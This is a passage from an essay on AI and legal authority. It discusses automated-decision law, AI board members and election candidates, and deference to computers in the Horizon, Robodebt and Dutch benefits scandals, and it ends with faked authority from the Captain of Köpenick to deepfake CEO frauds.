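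Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

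This seems to push organizations toward using AI as a tool and having a person sign off on the result, which leaves a loophole if that person approves everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

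The ruling is relevant to the parking officer who approves every suggestion unread. Drivers still obey because she signed, but a court that followed SCHUFA could treat the software's suggestion as the decision and ask whether any law permits it. That would not make the software an office-holder, because the duties under Article 22 fall on the organization that processes the data, as they did on SCHUFA.

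### Company boards

Companies have announced AI directors more freely than governments have announced AI ministers. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, but the firm's managing partner later described VITAL as an observer. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi named an AI, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting board observer in 2024. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented its system SKAI as a voting board member.

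An AI that only observes a board is a tool, since the directors can ignore it. SKAI has the clearest claim to be an AI office-holder, but a company cannot make an AI's vote legally valid just by announcing it. Many company laws do not allow an AI to be a director. Delaware, where a large share of American corporations are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany requires the same for the boards of its stock corporations. Under such rules, human directors could agree to follow an AI's vote, but they would remain the directors, and anyone harmed by the result could accuse them of failing to use their own judgment.

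The American law professor Shawn Bayern found a possible way around the boardroom. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. It runs as follows:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement provides that the company will act as an autonomous system determines.
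3. The person transfers the system, and any rights in it, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but the software alone determines what the company does. The law does not treat the software as a person or as the holder of an office. It treats the software's output as the company's act, so this is a deemed decision in which a company takes the place of the human official.

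The argument is weakest at its last step, which leaves the company without a member. Under the uniform act on which many states have modelled their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern argued that the agreement could be drafted to avoid this, and also suggested having two companies own each other. A court might well refuse to read the statutes that way, since they were written for cases where a member dies and the heirs need time to take over. Even if Bayern is right, the company would have property and contractual rights but no right to command. It could acquire authority as an employer over workers who agree to follow instructions, but it would not have a public official's power to, for example, fine a driver.

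### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024.

These bans on AI personhood would mainly obstruct an AI office-holder where a statute reserves the office for a "person". Legal personhood allows an entity to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, while an office requires only a set of duties and powers. A city's planning committee, for example, can refuse a building permit even though it usually has no legal personality apart from the city's. Deemed decisions and the use of AI as a tool do not depend on AI personhood either, and in Bayern's scheme the company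 is the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed offices more directly and would have prevented AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

### AI candidates in elections

The AI candidates that have attracted attention all depended on a human who could legally stand. The table gives three examples.

| Election | Human candidate | What the candidate promised | Votes |
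|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | An AI would work out the city's policies | 4,013, third place |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, 2024 | Victor Miller | A chatbot called VIC would make the decisions | 327 |
| UK parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Steve Endacott | "AI Steve" would talk to residents and shape his votes | 179 |

In Cheyenne, Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector can run for office, and an AI is not one. Miller qualified, so he could stand. Had he won, he would have been the mayor and VIC his tool, even if he had kept his promise to follow it. Voters could not have made him keep that promise, and his orders would have been just as valid if he had ignored the chatbot from his first day.

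The vote totals are weak evidence of how many people would accept an AI in office. Most voters had other reasons to prefer a better-known candidate, and some of those who chose Matsuda, Miller or Endacott may have voted in protest or as a joke.

### Which barriers an ordinary statute could remove

Constitutions mainly protect high political offices and the courts, while most of the rules that affect a parking adjudicator, a benefits clerk or a company director are ordinary law.

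| Barrier | Kind of law | What it would take to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An Albanian minister must be eligible for parliament, and so a citizen | Constitution | A constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of all members of parliament |
| Germany entrusts judicial power to judges, whom lawyers generally take to be human | Constitution | An amendment, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers |
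| Germany assigns the permanent exercise of sovereign powers, as a rule, to public servants bound by service and loyalty | Constitution | An amendment, although "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions |
| German authorities may not fully automate discretionary decisions | Ordinary statute | A new statute, within constitutional limits |
| An Australian decision needs a mental process | Court ruling | A deeming provision, such as those for social security and migration |
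| Article 22 of the GDPR | EU regulation | A national law with safeguards can authorize particular decisions; only the EU can repeal the article |
| Delaware directors must be natural persons | Ordinary statute | A new state law |
| AI cannot be a legal person in Idaho, North Dakota or Utah | Ordinary statute | A new state law |

Albania's Constitutional Court derived its remarks on AI from the principle of the rule of law, so an ordinary statute might not be able to override them. The remarks seem to allow a law under which a program produces a decision and a named official is responsible for it, but a law that made the program itself responsible would be much harder to reconcile with them.

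A legislature also has little reason to create an AI office-holder. It can instead pass a deeming provision, which treats a program's decision as the decision of a human official or public body. A fine issued by the program then binds the driver just as firmly, the law of persons doesn't have to change, and the driver can sue the official or public body.

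## How readily institutions defer to procedures and computers

Courts, agencies and clerks often accept a program's output unchecked, and a deeming provision, which makes that output count as an official's decision, doesn't explain why. They deferred to procedures, and later to computers, long before anyone proposed an AI official. This deference ruined thousands of people in three scandals, in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, although nobody thought the computers involved held an office. If people in these cases trusted the machines themselves, an AI might win similar deference on its own, but if they trusted the institutions that used the machines, an institution would first have to adopt the AI.

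### Why decisions go unchecked

The oldest of these habits is the presumption of regularity. Courts assume that an official held the post he claimed and took the steps the law required, unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. If a driver contests a parking fine because she suspects that the city never properly appointed the warden, she has to offer some evidence for her suspicion. The city normally doesn't have to produce his letter of appointment. Without the presumption, the city could have to prove its officials' appointments in almost any case.

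The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) that courts presume officials have properly discharged their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The presumption concerns how officials acted, so it does not prove that the driver overstayed. It can also weaken. In 2025 several American federal judges questioned whether the government still deserved the presumption in their courtrooms, after officials had given them unreliable information.

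A separate presumption covers machines. English courts had long assumed that traffic lights and similar devices were in working order, and they now assume the same of computers. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) states the rule for criminal cases: a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a theft trial that depends on accounting software, the presumption works as follows:

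1. The prosecutor produces a printout that shows money missing.
2. The court assumes that the software recorded the transactions correctly.
3. The defendant has to point to some evidence of a fault.
4. If she does, the prosecutor must prove that the software was reliable.

Defendants get stuck at the third step because faulty accounting software can produce a plausible balance, whereas a broken traffic light usually looks broken. The error logs that would expose the fault also belong to the other side.

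Officials who can overrule a computer may have personal reasons not to. Suppose software recommends fining a driver who says he was taking someone to hospital. If the parking officer confirms the fine and the driver was telling the truth, she can say she followed the procedure. If she cancels it and he was lying, the mistake is hers alone, and her superiors decide on her promotion. It is therefore safest for her to agree with the software even when she thinks it is wrong.

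Lack of time has the same effect. An officer who receives 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and a phone call to the hospital would take up the time for several drivers. ProPublica reported an extreme case in 2023, in which doctors at the private American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

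From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change a person's profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The reasons given included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate of changes does not by itself prove undue deference, since clerks would also have had little reason to change profiles that were nearly always right. But lack of time and fear of supervisors have nothing to do with whether the profiles were right.

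### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed agents, used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible.

Faults in the software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. A sub-postmaster could pay the difference herself, or sign accounts she did not believe so that the branch could open the next day. If she signed, the Post Office could prosecute her for false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to that charge after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft, so no jury considered whether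 any money was missing.

The Post Office investigated these cases and, in England and Wales, usually prosecuted them itself. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams later established the scale. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people went to prison and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. Williams also found that 59 people had contemplated suicide and ten had attempted it, and he saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what they went through.

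#### What the presumption contributed

Until 2000, the law in England and Wales gave defendants more protection. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti explained that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that recommends legal reforms. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Chakrabarti argued that the change in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

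The presumption's own effect is uncertain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* supports the criticism but reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone had quoted the presumption. Two well-known cases suggest that it mattered more as a background assumption than as a rule lawyers argued about.

Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove his accounts wrong because he had signed them, a burden that did not depend on the presumption about computers. The judge also concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 and went bankrupt.

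Seema Misra had lawyers and an expert witness at her trial for theft in 2010. The expert could suggest ways in which Horizon might have gone wrong but could not show that any of them had happened at her branch in Surrey. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant. Her case illustrates why Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* considers the presumption unsafe even though it is rebuttable. Rebutting it requires information about the system's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

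Williams concluded that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon was capable of error. But for practical purposes, he said, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." The version that replaced it in 2010 also had bugs, and some employees knew about them.

#### Twenty years to a judgment

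The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but the prosecutions continued for several more years. The turning point was a group action by 555 claimants, in which the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. The Post Office had already agreed to pay the claimants about £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money to "defend the indefensible".

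The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. That June the voluntary inquiry became statutory, which gave its chair the power to compel witnesses and documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Even so, most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, caused a public outcry. Parliament passed a law that May to overturn them all at once. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* puts their number at around 900.

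Williams estimates that about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, reported that more than £1.2 billion had gone to 9,100 of them. Nobody has yet stood trial for the wrongful prosecutions. Police were focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

#### Reform in 2026

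The presumption has survived. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, but by early 2026 had not proposed a new law. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. In March she proposed another, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, met the minister and came to believe that the minister planned to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. He complained that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament.

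Other countries have stricter rules for digital evidence. Arbuthnot quoted a letter in which the minister herself had written that France requires proof that such evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output, and that India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed that these countries' criminal courts still functioned.

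AI makes it harder to decide what to test. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems that work with probabilities. Both rules depend on whether the computer was operating properly. That test suits a ledger, which has gone wrong if its totals are wrong. But a language model can operate exactly as its designers intended and still make a false statement, so a court would learn little from proof that it was working properly.

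A proposed American rule avoids this difficulty by testing the output as if it were testimony. Draft Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025) would let a court admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met the standard for expert witnesses, who must apply reliable methods to sufficient facts. The committee reviewed the draft again in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the rule's fate was uncertain earlier in the year, but that litigators had warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

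### Robodebt: deference to an unlawful calculation

Horizon's figures were wrong because of hidden faults. The Australian scheme known as Robodebt did its arithmetic correctly, but the method was unlawful.

From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Officers had previously asked employers for details when the two did not match. Robodebt shifted that work to the recipients, who often had to find payslips several years old. If they did not supply them, the system divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

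For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no earnings while she is on benefits. The system spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which comes to A$500 each. She therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight in which she claimed benefits, and the system calculates a debt she does not owe.

The Federal Court of Australia recorded in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In her July 2023 report, Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

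Holmes established that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that such averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not know that someone had won. A successful appeal cancelled only that recipient's debt, and the system kept producing others.

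Weber considered the right to appeal to a higher office a normal feature of legal authority. Robodebt shows that such an appeal protects people only if the lower office has to apply the ruling to everyone else. Most recipients had reason to think that a government department knew the law on its own benefits, and many paid debts they did not owe. On the definitions used here, the department was faking its entitlement to the money, whether or not its officials understood this.

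### The Dutch benefits affair: deference by judges

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and recovered the money if a parent turned out not to qualify. Its officials interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove she had paid her own small share of the costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. Someone who had received €10,000 in benefits could owe all of it because of a missing payment of a few hundred euros.

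The officials used a computer model to help decide whom to examine. It gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The officials who reviewed the high-risk applications had the power to disagree with the model, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why the scores were high.

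Officials, not the model, imposed the repayments, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their interpretation for years. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only in October 2019, and in 2021 it acknowledged that it had done so too late. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticized parliament and the administrative courts. Officials estimated at the time that around 26,000 parents were affected. The government resigned in January 2021.

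This affair shows that human review can fail at every level even when no one places much faith in a computer. The judges ruled against parents because they deferred to the tax authority's reading of a statute, not because of the risk scores. They might have done the same if clerks had chosen the files by hand.

### Experiments on obeying machines

Experimenters, unlike inquiries, can give people the same instruction from a person and from a machine. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) did this at the University of Manitoba in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* They asked 27 people to change file extensions by hand, a tedious task that grew to batches of thousands. When participants wanted to stop, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Of those supervised by the man, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those supervised by the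 robot.

Even 46% is a lot for a toy-sized robot, but each group had only about a dozen people. The participants also knew that they were in a university laboratory, so some may have obeyed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In that case, they were deferring to the researchers' authority.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), participants trusted a robot more in an emergency. Robinette and colleagues had the robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it lose its way. It carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so people could reasonably assume that whoever ran the building had put it there to guide evacuations. They also had only seconds to decide.

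In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) compared how people responded to unethical instructions from a human and from an AI, using four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People followed the AI less often throughout, including in an experiment with real money at stake. This was partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. Responses varied a good deal, however, and people who generally comply without dissent behaved differently from others.

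None of these participants were officials weighing advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on that situation in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and included other information that should have made them doubt it. If participants had automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine despite such warnings, they would have been more willing to follow the algorithm than the expert.

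Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in three experiments, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants in the second experiment did show what the researchers call selective adherence: they were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that it had made them more alert to discrimination.

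These results count against the idea that officials defer more to computers than to human experts. They do not show that officials are good at resisting bad advice, because people can rely too much on both algorithms and experts, and a comparison between the two would not detect this.

Experienced staff sometimes catch a computer's mistakes. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to estimate the risk to each child, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong. Unlike the Dutch officials, they could see other information about the family.

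#### Language models at work

A language model gives reasons for its advice, which can make a mistake harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors trained in the use of AI diagnosed six cases. One group could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second scored 73%. The trial was small, and no group received the same errors from a senior colleague, so a person might have misled the doctors just as easily.

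*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work, who described 936 tasks. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. The results are self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether trust in the AI caused people to scrutinize its work less. If it did, people would probably check less as models improve and they trust them more, and the remaining errors would be more likely to get through.

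There is less evidence about officials. In a trial that the British government reported in 2025, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. That estimate does not measure how many wrong answers they accepted.

### The machine or the institution behind it

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give arguments relevant to both readings. They warn that automated systems give an illusion of objectivity, and that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives. These effects would favour deference to the machine itself. But they also point out that organizations using these systems may already hold legitimate power, as employers do when they hire and fire. People would then be accepting an authority they already recognized, now exercised through new equipment.

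The Polish clerks' belief that the computer was objective is evidence of deference to the machine, and so is the behaviour of the people who followed a robot they had just seen get lost. The legal presumption is also evidence, because it applies to computers regardless of who owns them, and a court therefore starts with the same assumption about a corner shop's till as about a national network.

When researchers compared humans and machines, people followed the machine no more than the human, and often less. In the Horizon case, the people who used the system every day were the first to doubt it, but they paid anyway because their contracts, and then the courts, required it. Blind faith in computers cannot explain the Post Office's conduct, because it kept vouching for Horizon when its own staff had reason to know it was unreliable. It had prosecutions and a reputation to defend. The Australian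 and Dutch authorities could have applied the same harsh rules with pen and paper, though they would have reached fewer people.

Separating facts from duties resolves much of the disagreement. Jurors may well have trusted Horizon, or the witnesses who vouched for it, on whether money was missing, but nobody thought Horizon had a right to demand the money. The Post Office made that demand, and a sub-postmaster who paid from her own savings while disbelieving the figure was obeying only the Post Office. In Weber's terms, the computer had no authority in any of the three scandals, even where its output determined what people had to pay.

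A system's supplier can still gain power over an institution's decisions, as the parking company could. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that COMPAS gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over who stayed in jail before trial. Fujitsu had comparable influence because only its engineers could say what had happened inside Horizon.

### What ended the deference

By coincidence, the decisive court orders and judgments in the three scandals came within three months of one another.

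| Scandal | Warnings that failed to stop it | What broke the deference | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters' complaints from the first years; press reports from 2009 | High Court judgment against the Post Office, December 2019 | 20 years from the first installations |
| Robodebt | Legal advice in 2014; tribunal rulings in 2017 | A test case that the government conceded, November 2019 | More than 4 years from the start of the scheme |
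| Dutch benefits affair | A critical report by the National Ombudsman in 2017 | The highest administrative court changed its interpretation, October 2019 | At least 5 years from the mass stoppage of benefits that the Ombudsman examined |

Legal action, politicians and journalists brought about these changes. The 555 sub-postmasters succeeded after a commercial funder paid for their case and their experts gained access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. In Australia, a legal aid organization brought the test case. In the Netherlands, a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists forced the disclosure of the tax authority's files. Better software did not bring about any of the changes, and prosecutions continued after the Post Office replaced the first version of Horizon in 2010. Individual complaints did not bring them about either, because an institution could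 treat each one as a separate dispute with a careless or dishonest person.

People stopped deferring when a human institution with a stronger claim to obedience contradicted the first one. That supports the view that their deference had come from the institution. An AI official whose decisions went wrong would probably keep its standing as long as the body that appointed it defended it, and could then lose it suddenly.

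The British courts' reversal on Horizon did not extend to other software. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler program called Capture, which sub-postmasters loaded from floppy disks. In May 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office would contest three appeals against convictions based on Capture and another early system, although its chair had told members of parliament in January that Parliament should overturn such convictions as a group. One appeal is on behalf of the late Patricia Owen. The commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice was then reviewing about 30 more cases that predate Horizon.

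## Faked authority: commands that only seem to come from someone entitled

The sub-postmasters who repaid shortfalls that did not exist were obeying a real institution, the Post Office, but a forger represents none. People who believe the forger still obey in the same way, which makes faked authority a puzzle for Weber. If legitimacy is the belief of those who obey, a fake that everyone believes seems to have as much legitimacy as the real authority.

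A driver who pays a forged parking fine believes that the city issued it, but the city can show that it did not. How far anyone can disprove such a belief depends on the type of authority.

### Appointment, descent and recognition

A false claim to hold an office is the easiest kind of faked authority to disprove, because a valid appointment leaves a record. If the city never appointed a man as a parking warden, he is not one, even if every driver in town has paid him for years, and a clerk can confirm this by checking the personnel files.

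Under the de facto officer doctrine, American courts often uphold the acts of an official whose appointment later turns out to be defective, because the public believed the official was entitled to act and had no practical way of knowing otherwise. But in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer if the office does not legally exist. If an AI fined drivers as "parking adjudicator" in a city that had never created the post, the doctrine would not make its fines valid, even if many drivers had paid them.

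Descent is also a fact, though often a harder one to check. Weber noted that once charisma becomes hereditary, an heir's right no longer depends on his subjects' recognition, and he may have no charisma of his own. A false heir therefore remains false even if the whole country accepts him. In 1605 a man claiming to be Ivan the Terrible's son Dmitry, who had died as a child, took the Russian throne. Conspirators killed him within a year, and Dmitry's mother, who had acknowledged him as her son, then disowned him. His subjects had to rely on witnesses, and a claimant with an army can pressure witnesses.

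In some religions, priestly authority comes from a ritual rather than from descent. If consecration makes someone a priest, his powers do not depend on his character. A saintly man with forged ordination papers is therefore not a priest, even though a wicked man ordained by a bishop is. The Donatists, a Christian movement in Roman North Africa, rejected the doctrine that a priest's powers are independent of his character.

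Personal charisma can't be checked against a register, family tree or ceremony. There is only the followers' recognition, which they think can be mistaken. Weber observed that when disciples have to identify a new leader, the minority may turn out to be right, and choosing the wrong person is an offence that requires atonement. But an outsider has no independent way to tell which candidate has charisma.

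An outsider can sometimes show that a proof of charisma was false, for instance that a man whom a healer claimed to cure of lameness had never been lame. If the followers leave when they find out, the healer's authority depended on a trick, but if they stay because they still think him holy, he has as much charisma as any honest healer. Charisma does not depend on the leader's sincerity either. Weber put Joseph Smith, who he thought might have been a swindler, in the same category as Kurt Eisner, the socialist who led the Bavarian revolution of 1918 and who, Weber thought, was carried away by his own success as a demagogue.

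It is much easier to prove that someone has impersonated a charismatic leader than to settle whether the leader's gift is real. People may disagree about whether a preacher has a divine gift, but they can find out whether he made a particular telephone call.

### The Captain of Köpenick

Wilhelm Voigt was a 57-year-old shoemaker who had been sentenced to a total of 25 years for theft, forgery and burglary. On 16 October 1906 he put on a second-hand captain's uniform of the Prussian Guards, stopped four soldiers and their sergeant near a barracks in Berlin, and told them to follow him. He sent the sergeant to report to his superiors, collected six more soldiers from a shooting range, and took the soldiers by train to Köpenick, a town east of the city.

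The soldiers guarded the exits of the town hall while Voigt arrested the mayor and the treasurer. Passing policemen sealed off the area on his orders, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The Captain of Köpenick Badge*. He confiscated 4,002 marks from the treasury, signed a receipt with the name of one of his former prison wardens, and sent his prisoners to Berlin under guard. He ordered the remaining soldiers to stay at their posts for half an hour, then took the train back to Berlin.

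Legal authority helped Voigt because soldiers obey a rank and do not need to know the man who holds it. A village chief's retainers, by contrast, have known him for years and would be unlikely to take orders from a stranger wearing his coat. Weber considered the modern army essentially a bureaucratic organization. In any organization of that size, people have to take orders from strangers, whom they recognize as superiors by outward signs, and Voigt had bought those signs in second-hand shops.

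The soldiers were also used to carrying out orders without judging them, so Voigt didn't have to convince them that the mayor deserved arrest. The sergeant was the person best placed to ask questions, but he had to leave when a captain told him to. Once ten soldiers were following Voigt, the police had more reason to think he was a captain.

On Weber's definition, the soldiers owed a captain obedience only within the sphere of his office, which hardly included emptying a town's treasury. The mayor seems to have seen this. The writer G. K. Chesterton recounted that month that the mayor asked for a warrant, and that Voigt pointed to the soldiers' bayonets and said, "These are my authority". A citizen under legal authority should ask for a warrant, as the mayor did. If the mayor gave in because of the bayonets, he was submitting to power. The soldiers and policemen obeyed a faked authority,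 and their obedience gave Voigt real power over the mayor.

Voigt told the police to stop telephone calls from the post office to Berlin for an hour, evidently because a call to any headquarters would have revealed that nobody had ordered the arrests. But his prisoners were on their way to a military guardhouse in Berlin, where officers could look for the order and would find none. The same hierarchy that had supplied him with soldiers could therefore end his command within hours.

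A former cellmate who knew of Voigt's plans went to the police, hoping for a reward, and they arrested Voigt ten days after the raid. He received a four-year sentence, but the Kaiser pardoned him in August 1908. *Released from Prison*, a newspaper report from that month, mentions "one or two imitators", so exposing one false captain had not stopped others from trying. Voigt went on to sign photographs and appear before paying theatre audiences as the Captain of Köpenick, but soldiers would no longer have obeyed him.

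### Fake executives and a fake secretary of state

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call. On the call he saw what he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues, but they were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

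The false colleagues had much the same effect as Voigt's soldiers, because an order looks more legitimate when other people seem to accept it. The police believed that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance. If so, as the Hong Kong government noted in *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, nobody on the screen responded to anything the employee said. The employee still did what a conscientious subordinate would do. Unlike Voigt's order, this one did not look far outside the office's powers, because a finance chief may normally tell staff to make payments. The order was false only because it did not come from the finance chief.

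According to the same reply, the Hong Kong police had kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had received three cases by the end of May 2024. One involved false loan applications. In the other two, fraudsters posed as the finance chief of a British head office, and the later one cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. The police had also found or received reports of 21 deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, but knew of nobody who had lost money as a direct result. The numbers are tiny, and some victims may not have come forward. But the pattern fits Weber's distinction between influence and authority, because viewers are free to ignore a celebrity's investment tip, whereas employees think they have to follow their superior's instructions.

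In a much larger case now before a New York court, prosecutors allege that three people helped steal about $129 million by using AI to imitate chief executives (The Korea Times, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys*, 2026). The supposed executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal and referred them to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who told them where to send the money. If the allegations are true, the scheme combined two kinds of deference. The employee owed the chief executive obedience, but probably trusted the lawyer for professional knowledge, as a patient trusts a physician. IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* adds that the scheme targeted thousands of companies between about July 2024 and February 2026, and that some attempts failed.

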